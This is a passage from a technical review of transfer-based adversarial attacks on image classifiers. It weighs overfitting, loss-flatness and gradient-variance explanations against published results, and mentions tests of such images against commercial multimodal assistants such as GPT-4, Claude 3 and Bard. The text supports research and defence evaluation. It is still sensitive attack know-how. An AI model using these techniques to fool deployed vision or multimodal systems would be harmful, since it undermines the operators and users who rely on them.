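It is possible to apply the theorem in another way, by fixing the surrogate and treating only the transformations as random. The draws are then independent, but the "population" consists of transformed copies of that one surrogate. The bound covers success under new transformations of the image, which is what Athalye and colleagues wanted for their turtle, and leaves out success on new models. Write $\hat L_m$ for the surrogate's average loss over $m$ draws and $L_T$ for its average over all transformations. Then

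$$\hat L_m - L_P = (\hat L_m - L_T) + (L_T - L_P).$$

More draws shrink only the first bracket. Results from Guo and colleagues are consistent with this limit. Their attack combines random transformations with random noise. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a vision transformer as the target, its success rate rose from 58.7% with about 25 copies per step to 71.2% with 100, but only to 76.3% with 900.

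### Whether transfer falls as the attack continues

Saying that an attack overfits the surrogate may only restate that it succeeds there and fails on other models. To explain the failure, the overfitting account must also predict something else. A network that overfits often gets worse on test data as training continues. If attacks overfit in the same way, transfer should fall as the attack takes more steps, and augmentation should prevent or delay this.

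Early experiments seemed to confirm the overfitting explanation. Dong and colleagues found that, without momentum, transfer fell between one step and ten. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) reported declines between one and twenty steps for several unaugmented attacks, including the momentum attack. But Dong and colleagues set the step size to $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so taking more steps also meant taking smaller ones. Under that rule, a pixel's change reaches the limit $\epsilon$ only if its update has the same sign at every step, so the longer attack usually changes the image less in total than a single full-sized step.

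Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, kept the step size fixed and found instead that transfer from a ResNet-50 surrogate rose with the number of steps, levelled off, and ended up higher than with a single step. They saw similar trends with momentum, DI and the translation kernel. They concluded that the iterated attack had transferred badly because it took too few steps, and partly because its perturbation was smaller. Perturbation size cannot be the whole reason, since the single step changes every pixel by the full amount and still transfers less well than the long attack.

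Most other evidence supports them. Yao and colleagues saw transfer rise steadily over 20 steps of an unaugmented ensemble attack. Xie and colleagues, using DI and also a fixed step size, saw it rise between 15 and 31 steps, except against robust models when they added momentum. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), augmented attacks are close to their best after 50 steps and then level off. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, found that more steps usually help but sometimes hurt.

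Targeted attacks are a better test because they take much longer to converge. Qin, Fan and colleagues ran them for up to 400 steps in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022). Their success rates for two pairs of networks, without momentum, were:

| Surrogate and target model | Augmentation | 10 steps | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
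| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | None | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| | DI | 8.4% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 62.6% |
| | Admix | 23.6% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 55.6% | 54.6% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | None | 1.8% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| | DI | 6.3% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 32.0% | 30.2% |
| | Admix | 16.4% | 32.6% | 30.3% | 28.8% | 29.3% |

The predicted decline appears in places, but it is small, and augmentation doesn't reliably remove it. The decline also cannot explain augmentation's gains. Stopping early is the usual remedy for a network that gets worse with training, but in the first pair, stopping the plain attack at its best point would give 5.5%, against 62.6% for DI. DI was also well ahead after ten steps, long before the plain attack began to decline.

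The analogy is also a poor guide to which remedies will work. Xie and colleagues describe both momentum and DI as ways to reduce overfitting, but in the first pair, momentum alone raised targeted success at 400 steps only from 4.5% to 6.3%. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, likewise found that DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer while momentum alone made little difference. They suggest that momentum steadies the attack's direction without making it more accurate, whereas random transformations make the gradient less specific to the surrogate. The analogy doesn't explain why augmentation should harm attacks made on robust surrogates, as Jiang and Chen found.

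All the results above are compatible with a weaker version of the explanation, in which the plain gradient depends on peculiarities of the surrogate from the first steps and augmentation reduces that dependence. This version does not explain what the peculiarities are or why a random resize would suppress them. Xie and colleagues ended their paper with a more specific hypothesis, which they did not test. They suggested that networks trained on the same data may have similar decision boundaries, and that an image that stays adversarial under small transformations may lie in a whole region that fools the surrogate, which would give it a better chance of fooling other networks too.

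## The flatness explanation

Researchers usually restate Xie and colleagues' hypothesis about whole adversarial regions in terms of flatness. An adversarial image on a broad peak in the surrogate's loss should transfer better than one on a narrow peak, because small differences between models affect it less. Recent papers often take this link for granted. Tao, Peng and Wang, in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, describe the correlation as established, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) uses it as the basis for a new attack.

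The idea comes from training, where networks whose loss is flat around their final weights often do better on new data. The link is disputed even there. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that some networks with a sharp loss do well on test data, and that the correlation between flatness and test performance is weak in large networks.

### Flatness over images and flatness over weights

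Let $z$ be the finished adversarial image and $u$ a further small change to its pixels, with a Euclidean length of at most $\xi$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, use two measures. One is the largest fall in the surrogate's loss within that distance, and the other is the steepest slope within it, multiplied by the distance:

$$S_0(z) = \max_{\|u\|\le\xi}\big[\ell(z)-\ell(z+u)\big], \qquad S_1(z) = \xi \max_{\|u\|\le\xi}\|\nabla\ell(z+u)\|_2 .$$

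Smaller values mean a flatter surface. $S_0$ cannot exceed $S_1$, because the loss cannot fall by more than the distance times the steepest slope.

Flatness over weights differs from flatness around the image because the image stays fixed while the network's weights change. Papers sometimes confuse the two. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) defines flat maxima by small changes in the model's parameters, but the attacks it gives as examples search for flatness around the image.

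Flatness in the weights is connected to flatness in the input. If a network's first layer multiplies the image $z$ by a matrix $A$, then adding $u$ to the image has the same effect as adding $A u z^\top/\|z\|^2$ to $A$. So if the loss at $z$ changes little under any small change to the weights, it also changes little under small changes to $z$. But researchers usually measure weight flatness on clean training images, which does not guarantee a flat loss around an adversarial image.

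### The misalignment argument

The clearest reason to expect flat maxima to transfer comes from Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*. They conjecture that the target model's loss surface is roughly a shifted copy of the surrogate's, so $\ell'(z) = \ell(z - s)$ for some shift $s$. In one dimension, if the surrogate's loss has a peak at $z^*$ with curvature $h$, the target model's loss there is

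$$\ell'(z^*) \approx \ell(z^*) - \tfrac{1}{2} h s^2 .$$

A flatter peak loses less height under the same shift. Suppose a narrow peak has height 10 and curvature 8, while a wide one has height 8 and curvature 1. At a shift of 0.5, the narrow peak is still higher on the target model (9.0 against 7.9), but at a shift of 1, the wide peak is higher (7.5 against 6.0). A wide peak therefore transfers better only if it is high enough and the models differ enough for the narrow peak to lose its advantage.

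The argument assumes that the two surfaces have the same shape and that the shift between them is smaller than the width of the peak. Gubri and colleagues consider this most reasonable when the surrogate and the target model share an architecture or belong to the same family. As evidence, they plotted losses, averaged over 500 images, on the plane through a clean image and two adversarial versions of it. The contours for their surrogate and for a separately trained ResNet-50 had similar shapes but were shifted. A plane is a tiny part of a 150,000-dimensional space, so the plot is only weak evidence about the whole surface. Attacks also often end at the perturbation limit rather than at a true peak. The slope there is not zero, which is one reason to measure slope as well as curvature.

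Their method, LGV, makes the surrogate flatter over its weights. It takes a trained ResNet-50, trains it for a few more epochs at a high constant learning rate, and saves the weights four times per epoch. The attack then uses a different saved network at each step. To measure sharpness, Gubri and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the training loss in its most sharply curved direction over the weights. These are their results, without momentum:

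| Surrogate | Largest eigenvalue | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 558 | 45.3% | 5.3% |
| One network with the average of the saved weights | 30 | 84.9% | 12.2% |
| All saved networks in turn | 168 each | 95.4% | 25.3% |
| Original network, with DI | 558 | 75.0% | 15.2% |
| All saved networks in turn, with DI | 168 each | 93.8% | 38.9% |

Adversarial examples made on the averaged network transfer far better than those made on the original, as the argument predicts. But examples made on the collection of saved networks transfer even better, although each of those networks is sharper than the averaged one. Gubri and colleagues conclude that a single flat network from the collection is not enough, and that the variety of the weights matters too.

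The rows with DI are more relevant to augmentation. Adding DI to the LGV attack gains nothing against another ResNet-50 but gains 13.6 percentage points against Inception v3. Gubri and colleagues suggest that DI captures invariances to input changes that are shared across architectures. If so, DI contributes something that weight flatness does not, and it helps most against the kind of target model where the misalignment argument is least plausible.

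### Attacks that search for flat maxima

Other researchers search for flatness around the image itself. At each step, Qin and colleagues' reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) searches for the nearby change that most lowers the loss, then raises the loss at that point.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalise the slope instead. They assume that if two adversarial images come from the same clean image, the one with the gentler worst slope nearby will probably transfer better. The attack therefore solves

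$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\ell(x+\delta) - \lambda \max_{\|u\|\le\zeta}\|\nabla\ell(x+\delta+u)\|_2\Big].$$

Finding the steepest slope at every step is impractical, so the first experiment penalised the slope at one random nearby point instead. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the average attack success rate on seven unseen models rose by 5.3 percentage points without momentum and by 7.2 with it.

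Their full attack, penalised gradient norm (PGN), gains much more, but it also does more than penalise the slope. At each step, it makes 20 copies of the image with noise of up to $3\epsilon$ per pixel, computes the gradient at each copy and at a point a small step downhill from it, and averages all 40 gradients. On six unseen models, success averaged 72.8%, against 33.6% for the momentum attack. Variance tuning, which also uses 20 noisy copies but has no slope penalty, reached 53.1%, so averaging over noise may account for about half of PGN's gain. That half is equally consistent with the variance explanation. The downhill gradients do seem to help, since Ge and colleagues found that transfer was best when both kinds of gradient had equal weight.

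Qiu, Duan and colleagues' *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (2024) introduces an attack, NCS, that looks for regions where the loss has a high average and a low standard deviation. A later version of the paper calls this maximin expected flatness. NCS draws 20 random neighbours of the image, moves each a short way towards lower loss, and then increases the average loss at the resulting points minus $\lambda$ times its standard deviation. In the paper's settings $\lambda$ is about 0.0006, so the standard deviation penalty is close to negligible, and any flattening must come mainly from the moves towards lower loss.

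Qiu and colleagues also measured flatness directly, which few others have done. They ran nine attacks on 100 images and computed the loss slope, meaning the average change in the surrogate's loss per unit of distance between the finished image and random points near it. Five of the attacks show the pattern:

| Attack | Loss slope on ResNet-50 | Transfer from ResNet-50 | Loss slope on Inception v3 | Transfer from Inception v3 |
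|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.440 | 58.3% | 0.299 | 48.5% |
| Variance tuning | 0.349 | 79.3% | 0.229 | 71.5% |
| RAP | 0.065 | 79.6% | 0.051 | 79.7% |
| PGN | 0.100 | 89.4% | 0.095 | 89.4% |
| NCS | 0.063 | 94.0% | 0.034 | 92.1% |

Across all nine attacks, the rank correlation between slope and transfer was −0.90 on ResNet-50 and −0.87 on Inception v3. Flatter images generally transferred better, but there were large exceptions. On ResNet-50, variance tuning and RAP transferred equally well although their slopes differed by a factor of five. RAP's images were flatter than PGN's on both surrogates, yet they transferred about ten percentage points less often. Qiu and colleagues found that transfer correlated more strongly with the standard deviation of the loss, but that measure varied by only about 4% between the best and worst attacks.

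A correlation across attacks also cannot isolate the effect of flatness, because the attacks differ in how many gradients they average and where they compute them. Ge et al. and Qiu et al. both acknowledge that they have no theory connecting flatness to transfer.

### Vanished gradients and deceptive flatness

A surface can be flat for the wrong reason. Gubri and colleagues note that the flattest possible loss would be one whose gradients had vanished entirely, which would give the attack nothing to follow. An ordinary clean image comes close to this. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

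$$\nabla_x \ell = J^\top (p - e_y),$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, and $J$ is the Jacobian of the classifier's raw scores. The length of $p - e_y$ is at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, that length is at most 0.0014. The loss is then almost perfectly flat around an image that fools nobody. A successful targeted attack flattens its own loss in the same way, as the probability of the chosen label approaches one.

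Flatness can therefore explain differences in transfer only between images with similarly high losses. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* makes the same point about attack design, where an attack has to keep the loss maximum high while flattening it. In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, every image fooled its surrogate, which excludes the extreme case, but their losses could still differ.

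Zhang and colleagues raise a different problem, which they call deceptive flatness, where an image sits on a small plateau close to a steep drop. They argue that RAP can get stuck in a poor region if its search radius is too small, and that PGN can mistake the plateau for a truly flat region. But $S_0$ cannot exceed $S_1$, so a small $S_1$ rules out any large drop within the radius. PGN can make this mistake only because it samples slopes at random instead of finding the steepest one, or because the drop lies outside the radius. The objection is a good reason to distrust how attacks estimate flatness, but it does not undermine the misalignment argument.

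Zhang and colleagues' attack combines both measures. From Inception v3, its success rate averaged 91.9% on six unseen convolutional networks, compared with 87.0% for PGN and 79.0% for RAP. However, the combined flatness term has a weight of only about 0.003. Nearly all of the update is an equally weighted sum of gradients at four nearby points for each of 20 samples, or 80 gradients per step, twice as many as PGN uses. When the researchers removed the extra gradients and kept the flatness term, the attack did much worse. They attribute this to the flatness term sometimes reversing the attack's direction, but the results are also consistent with most of the gain coming from averaging.

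### Bounds on transfer

Fan and colleagues tried to supply the missing theory. Let $D = \ell' - \ell$ be the difference between the target model's loss and the surrogate's. For small perturbations, and under several assumptions about the images and the surrogate, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\,[D(x+\delta)^2] \le M + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|_2^2\,\|\nabla \ell(x+\delta)\|_2^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|_2^2 \sum_i \Big|\frac{\partial^2 \ell(x+\delta)}{\partial x_i^2}\Big|\Big].$$

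$M$ depends on how much the two models' losses and gradients differ on clean images, and $C$ is at most 1. The second term measures the slope at the adversarial image, and the third measures the curvature. A small total means the image loses little of its effect when transferred to the target model.

Fan and colleagues conclude that flatness does not guarantee transfer, because an image can have a small slope and a large curvature. This conclusion depends on a narrow definition of flatness that excludes curvature, which the ordinary sense includes. Their third term is therefore a reason to use a better measure of flatness, and hardly refutes the explanation. $M$ is a more serious limit, since flattening the surrogate's loss does not reduce it. The bound is also unlikely to be tight in practice, because the perturbation can be large. With $\epsilon = 16/255$ and an image 224 pixels wide, $\|\delta\|_2^2$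 can reach 593.

Other bounds have a similar form. The one by Zhang and colleagues adds a flatness term to the largest difference between the surrogate's and the target model's losses near the image. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a benefit from flatness, provided the shift between the surrogate and target model is controlled, and reports a supporting ablation. In both cases, flatness helps only when the models are already similar enough.

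Despite their conclusion, Fan and colleagues propose an attack that penalises the average slope around the image. Its objective is very similar to that of PGN, because Ge and colleagues also sample points around the image. Fan and colleagues nevertheless call the two attacks fundamentally different, saying that PGN penalises the slope only at the image itself. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the new attack fooled a vision transformer on 93.5% of images, against 82.3% for block shuffling and 62.6% for RAP. Searching for flatness can evidently produce excellent transfer, even between quite different architectures, although this attack also averages gradients at random nearby points.

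### Whether augmentation flattens the maximum

An augmented attack favours images whose loss stays high when they are resized, shifted or mixed. This is a form of flatness, but only along those transformations. Shifting a detailed photograph by a few pixels can change many pixel values by much more than $\epsilon$, so the shifted copy may lie far outside the small neighbourhood that $S_0$ and $S_1$ describe. A high loss on the copy therefore does not imply a flat loss close to the image. Adding small random noise is an exception because the noisy copies lie close to the image.

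Direct measurements of how augmentation affects flatness would settle the question, but the main flatness studies did not make them. Qiu et al. measured nine attacks, none of which resizes, shifts, crops or mixes the image. Ge et al. and Zhang et al. plotted loss surfaces to show that their own attacks reach flatter maxima, but they compared these attacks with other gradient-based attacks, not with augmentation alone.

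There is some indirect evidence in the experiments that combine the two approaches. If DI worked only by flattening the maximum, it should add less to an attack that already seeks flatness. Ge and colleagues made images on Inception v3 with and without DI, and their results for unseen target models average as follows:

| Attack | Three standard target models | Three robust target models |
|---|---|---|
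| Momentum | 48.6% | 18.5% |
| DI | 67.4% | 26.6% |
| PGN | 87.1% | 58.5% |
| PGN with DI | 90.9% | 71.9% |

On the standard target models, DI adds 18.8 percentage points to the momentum attack but only 3.8 to PGN, which left little room for improvement. On the robust models, where there was plenty of room, DI adds 8.1 points to the momentum attack and 13.4 to PGN. This is hard to explain if DI and PGN do the same thing. It suggests that DI has some other effect, and that researchers apply the flatness explanation to augmentation based mostly on evidence from methods designed to find flat maxima.

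Jiang and Chen found that DI does harm on robust surrogates, which is a further difficulty for the flatness explanation. Those surrogates already have smoother losses, so the explanation predicts only a smaller benefit from DI.

### Flatness on contrastive encoders

For a contrastive encoder, the cosine similarity $c$ takes the place of the loss. Let $\hat f$ and $\hat r$ be the image embedding $f(z)$ and the reference embedding $r$ scaled to length one, and $J_f$ the encoder's Jacobian. The gradient is

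$$\nabla c = \frac{1}{\|f(z)\|}\, J_f^\top\big(\hat r - c\,\hat f\big), \qquad \|\hat r - c\,\hat f\| = \sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

The slope therefore vanishes as $c$ approaches 1, whatever the encoder. If an untargeted attack uses the clean image's own embedding as its reference, it starts at $c = 1$, where the gradient is exactly zero, and needs a random first step to leave that point. A targeted attack's loss gets flatter as the attack succeeds, simply because $c$ rises. The effect is modest at the similarities that Zhao, Pang and colleagues reported in 2023, since the factor $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ is still 0.82 at $c = 0.570$. The effect grows quickly at higher similarities, so measurements of flatness on CLIP should compare images with equal similarity to the reference.

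Gubri, Ge, Qiu, Zhang and their colleagues all measured or plotted flatness on ImageNet classifiers, so their evidence for CLIP is indirect. The misalignment argument is also harder to apply to CLIP. Its encoders differ in architecture and patch size, so there is little reason to expect one encoder's loss surface to be a shifted copy of another's. The argument is more plausible for encoders that share a design and differ only in training. When the target model contains the surrogate encoder itself, as LLaVA contains CLIP's, the encoder's loss surface has not shifted, and flatness should matter less.

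Fan and colleagues tested their attack on two commercial systems, GPT-4 and Claude 3, using 100 adversarial images generated with a ResNet-50 classifier. A volunteer rated how well each description matched its image on a five-point scale, and gave one of the two lowest scores to 56% of GPT-4's descriptions and 62% of Claude 3's. The paper reports no scores for clean images or other attacks on these models, so it is again unclear how much the search for flatness contributed.

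SSA-CWA is the best-known attempt to use flatness against multimodal models. It combines spectrum simulation, the frequency-domain augmentation, with CWA, which *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* classes as an attack that aims for flat regions. CWA borrows from sharpness-aware training, which looks for points where the loss is good throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers first tried SSA-CWA on Google's Bard chatbot in 2023. In a 2026 comparison by another team (Zhao et al.), it succeeded on 11% to 17% of images against three commercial models.

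Comparing these rates directly with those of crop-based attacks cannot show whether flatness matters. Crop-based attacks raise the similarity between a source crop and a reference crop, while SSA-CWA uses a different loss and no matched crops, so any gap could come from the loss, the augmentation or the search for flatness. SSA-CWA's own success is just as hard to attribute, because it combines an augmentation with a flatness-seeking optimiser. To isolate flatness, an experiment would have to keep the surrogates, loss, crops and number of gradients per step the same, and switch only the sharpness-aware step on and off.

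## The gradient-variance explanation

According to the variance explanation, the surrogate's gradient changes erratically between almost identical images, which hides a more useful direction. Augmentation helps because averaging removes these fluctuations. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an early "variance-reduced" attack on this basis. The attack averages the gradients from several copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, so that local fluctuations largely cancel.

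### Variance tuning

The best-known version comes from Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*. Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes the gradient at each step from a random sample of the training data. The gradient therefore varies from sample to sample, and several training methods are designed to reduce that variance. Wang and He wanted to do the same for attacks. The comparison is loose, because an attack on one surrogate uses the same model at every step and involves no random sampling. They instead use the variation in the gradient across inputs close to the image.

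Let $M(z)$ be the mean gradient over random changes to image $z$ of up to $\beta\epsilon$ per pixel. Wang and He define the "gradient variance" as the vector

$$v(z) = M(z) - \nabla\ell(z).$$

At each step, the attack adds the vector from the previous image to the current gradient, so it uses $\nabla\ell(z_t) + v(z_{t-1})$.

Although this vector measures a shift in the mean and not scatter, the method does average out local noise. Wang and He set the momentum factor to 1. If we ignore the division by the gradient's norm, the first step adds $\nabla\ell(z_0)$ to the momentum term, and the second adds $\nabla\ell(z_1) + M(z_0) - \nabla\ell(z_0)$, which cancels the first plain gradient. The same happens at every later step, leaving

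$$g_{t+1} = \nabla\ell(z_t) + \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} M(z_s).$$

Only the latest plain gradient remains, and neighbourhood averages replace all the earlier ones. *Season* (2026) lists variance tuning as both a gradient-stabilising method and an input-augmentation method. Both descriptions fit, because adding noise to the image is an augmentation.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised the momentum attack's success on Inception v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%, and both attacks fooled the surrogate every time. Wang and He found that using more than 20 noisy copies per step added little, and that the size of the neighbourhood mattered more. Changes of about 3 brightness levels out of 255 already helped considerably, and transfer to standard target models peaked at 24 levels, above the perturbation limit of 16. It is hard to attribute the effect of neighbourhood size to variance alone, because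 a wider neighbourhood also moves the mean gradient further from the plain gradient.

If augmentation worked only by removing local noise, it should add little to an attack that already averages over noisy copies. Wang and He added DI, the translation kernel and scaled copies to both attacks, all three at once:

| Attack made on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v4 | Success on a robust Inception v3 |
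|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| Momentum with the three augmentations | 85.4% | 64.1% |
| Variance tuning | 71.7% | 32.8% |
| Variance tuning with the three augmentations | 88.6% | 78.6% |

On Inception v4, the augmentations add 41.8 percentage points to the momentum attack and 16.9 to variance tuning, which had less room to improve. On the robust target model, where both attacks had plenty of room, they add 51.0 and 45.8 points, so averaging over small noise evidently does not replace the augmentations. Part of the gain on the robust model may come from the translation kernel, which works especially well against some defended models.

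### The smoothing theorem

Yun and colleagues proved that averaging over Gaussian noise makes the gradient change more slowly as the image changes. They assume that the surrogate's loss has a finite maximum slope $L$. Let $\hat g(z)$ be the expected gradient when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each pixel. Then for any two images $z$ and $z'$,

$$\|\hat g(z) - \hat g(z')\| \le \frac{L}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|z - z'\|.$$

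The proof rests on a standard property of smoothing. To differentiate an average taken over a bell curve, one can differentiate the bell curve and leave the rough function alone. The rough function here is the gradient, which is never longer than $L$, and the slope of the bell curve contributes the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. (The published theorem has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator, but the integral in its proof gives $\sigma$.)

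A second version covers any additive noise with a smooth probability density $q$. The bound becomes $L A$, where $A$ is the largest value of $\int |u\cdot\nabla q|$ over all directions $u$. The printed condition also needs correcting here, because it takes the absolute value after integrating. The integral of $u\cdot\nabla q$ is zero for any smooth density that fades to zero far away, so the printed condition would imply that the averaged gradient never changes.

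Most of the augmentations that matter in practice do not meet these conditions. Resizing, shifting, cropping, rotation and conversion to greyscale all change the image by an amount that depends on its content, so they are not additive noise. Scaled copies involve no random draw. Admix adds random content, but draws it from a finite gallery of images, so its distribution has no smooth density. The uniform noise in variance tuning also fails the condition as written, because its density drops abruptly to zero at the edges. A version of the theorem that allows such jumps would still give a finite bound for it. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm the condition for all their augmentations.

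The bound is also very loose at the scale of an attack. If $\sigma$ is 16/255, as large as the usual perturbation limit, the bound allows the averaged gradient to reverse completely, from length $L$ in one direction to length $L$ in the other, over a distance of 0.16. A single step of 1.6/255 on every pixel of a 224-pixel-wide image covers a distance of 2.4. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the effect but doesn't guarantee that gradients at successive steps will resemble each other. It also applies only to the expected gradient, and a gradient from one noisy copy is as rough as before.

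The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Yun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients during attacks on Inception v3. As they expected, attacks with more similar gradients tended to transfer better. But the attack with the most similar gradients, which added Gaussian noise to a standard set of augmentations, transferred slightly less well than their best mixture from a small set of augmentations, even though it averaged gradients over 165 copies per step and the mixture used only 30. They concluded that smoothness may not be the only factor.

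### More copies and stronger transformations

The gains from averaging more copies often stop early. If the scatter $V/m$ were the main obstacle, they should continue until little scatter remained, since each added copy lowers it. Yun and colleagues found that taking more samples in the existing attacks they tested barely improved transfer, and that a random 30 of the 165 copies in their largest mixture worked about as well as all of them. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that some attacks using several transformed copies did no better than the variant of DI that averages several resized copies.

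A transformation can also distort the image so much that the average is no longer useful. Yun and colleagues compared applying each augmentation to its own copy of the image with applying them one after another to the same copy. Chaining produces many more copies, since each augmentation multiplies their number. Yet average transfer from Inception v3 was only 26.1% with chaining, against 88.9% with separate copies. Inception v3 correctly classified only 21.0% of the clean images after chained augmentation, compared with 82.4% after separate augmentation. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports a milder case, in which scaling and Admix stopped helping once the attack also dropped random patches of the perturbation. The paper suggests that the combined augmentation was too strong to leave a realistic image.

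These failures come from bias in the gradient, which averaging cannot remove. The variance explanation is therefore better described as a trade-off. Augmentation should help when removing noise improves transfer more than the added distortion hurts it.

### The Scissors Effect

A trade-off of this kind implies that augmentation should do harm on a surrogate whose gradient has little noise to begin with. Robust surrogates are such a case, because adversarial training makes their gradients change little under small changes to the image. Jiang and Chen tested DI on both kinds of surrogate with the same momentum attack, 1,000 ImageNet images and four target models. Both surrogates in their main comparison are ResNet-50 networks:

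| Target model | Standard surrogate, no DI | Standard, with DI | Robust surrogate, no DI | Robust, with DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Against every target model, DI improved transfer from the standard surrogate and reduced it from the robust one. As Jiang and Chen raised the probability of applying DI from 0 to 1, the standard surrogate's success rate rose steadily and the robust surrogate's fell. They named this the Scissors Effect after the shape of the two curves. Even with DI, the robust surrogate transferred better than the standard one. A researcher who tests a defence with a robust surrogate and leaves DI on will overestimate the defence, because DI weakens the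 attack.

Jiang and Chen repeated the comparison with ten attacks, including variance tuning and block shuffling. Against Swin-B, DI lowered transfer from the robust surrogate in all ten cases and raised it from the standard one in nine. The attacks overlap in method and share the same images and models, so Jiang and Chen estimate that they amount to only four or five independent tests. The effects were also much smaller in this experiment, which used a different software library. DI's gain for the momentum attack on the standard surrogate fell from 13.2 percentage points to 0.2. The two libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

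Standard and robust networks can differ in many ways besides gradient noise. To isolate the strength of adversarial training, Jiang and Chen used six ResNet-50 networks that differ only in the size of the perturbations used to train them. They measured each network's signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$. The signal is the part of the gradient that stays the same when each pixel changes randomly by up to 1/255, and the noise is the part that varies. The ratio $\rho$ is the squared length of the signal divided by the expected squared length of the noise.

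| Training perturbation (out of 255) | $\rho$ | Success on Swin-B, no DI | Effect of DI on Swin-B (points) | Effect of DI on ViT-B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 1.0 | 41.2% | +13.0 | +16.0 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 88.4% | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 62.6 | 86.0% | −6.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 51.6 | 78.4% | −12.5 | −5.7 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 62.2% | −10.9 | −7.4 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 44.4% | −6.6 | −9.7 |

Against Swin-B, DI becomes harmful at the weakest level of adversarial training, which is also where most of the noise disappears. Against ViT-B, the first two effects are too small to distinguish from zero, and the harm is clear only from 2/255 onwards. The noise level does not explain how the harm grows. Between 0.5/255 and 4/255, $\rho$ falls, so DI has slightly more noise to remove, but it does more harm. The network in the last row is a bigger problem for the explanation, because its gradient is as noisy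 as a standard network's and DI is still harmful.

### Resizing and shifting

DI's random padding also shifts the image. Jiang and Chen separated this from the resizing by testing each alone and both together, using enlarged images so that they could vary the shift independently. The average success rates were:

| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
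| Standard | 47.3% | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Robust | 73.5% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

Resizing and shifting both improve transfer from standard surrogates, and shifting helps more. Both hurt transfer from robust surrogates, where resizing does about four times as much harm. Jiang and Chen attribute the difference to blurring. Resizing blends old pixels to compute each new one, which suppresses fine detail, while a small shift moves the detail without removing it. Losing some detail may do no harm to a standard surrogate's gradient, which is full of fine, erratic variation, but a robust surrogate's gradient is already smooth, so blurring mostly distorts it.

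If this is right, gentler blurring should do less harm. Jiang and Chen compared bilinear interpolation, the usual method of resizing, with bicubic interpolation, which preserves more detail. With bicubic resizing, the average loss on the robust surrogate fell from 10.4 to 5.1 percentage points, while the gain on the standard surrogate fell only from 14.9 to 13.3. The translation kernel, which blurs the gradient directly, did more harm, lowering the robust surrogate's success on Swin-B from 67.6% to 49.2%. The kernel is fixed, so the whole loss must come from the change in the mean.

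The amount of resizing matters less than expected under this account. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images only 32 pixels wide, Jiang and Chen found that shrinking the image by as little as one pixel lowered the scores of nine robust surrogates by 4.7 to 10.8 points. Much stronger resizing lowered them by about as much. Jiang and Chen have no explanation for why the harm doesn't grow with the distortion.

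### Measuring variance and bias

Jiang and Chen then measured both sides of the trade-off on 15 ImageNet surrogates. For each, they averaged 20 draws of the DI gradient and divided the variance of that average by the variance of a single plain gradient under small input noise. A ratio below 1 means the DI average is less noisy than the plain gradient. They also measured the gradient bias as a fraction of the plain gradient's length. The table below lists ten of the surrogates. The column for one draw gives their ratio multiplied by 20, because the variance of an average of $m$ draws is $V/m$.

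| Surrogate | $\rho$ | Variance ratio, 20 draws | Variance ratio, 1 draw | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.7 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 0.94 |
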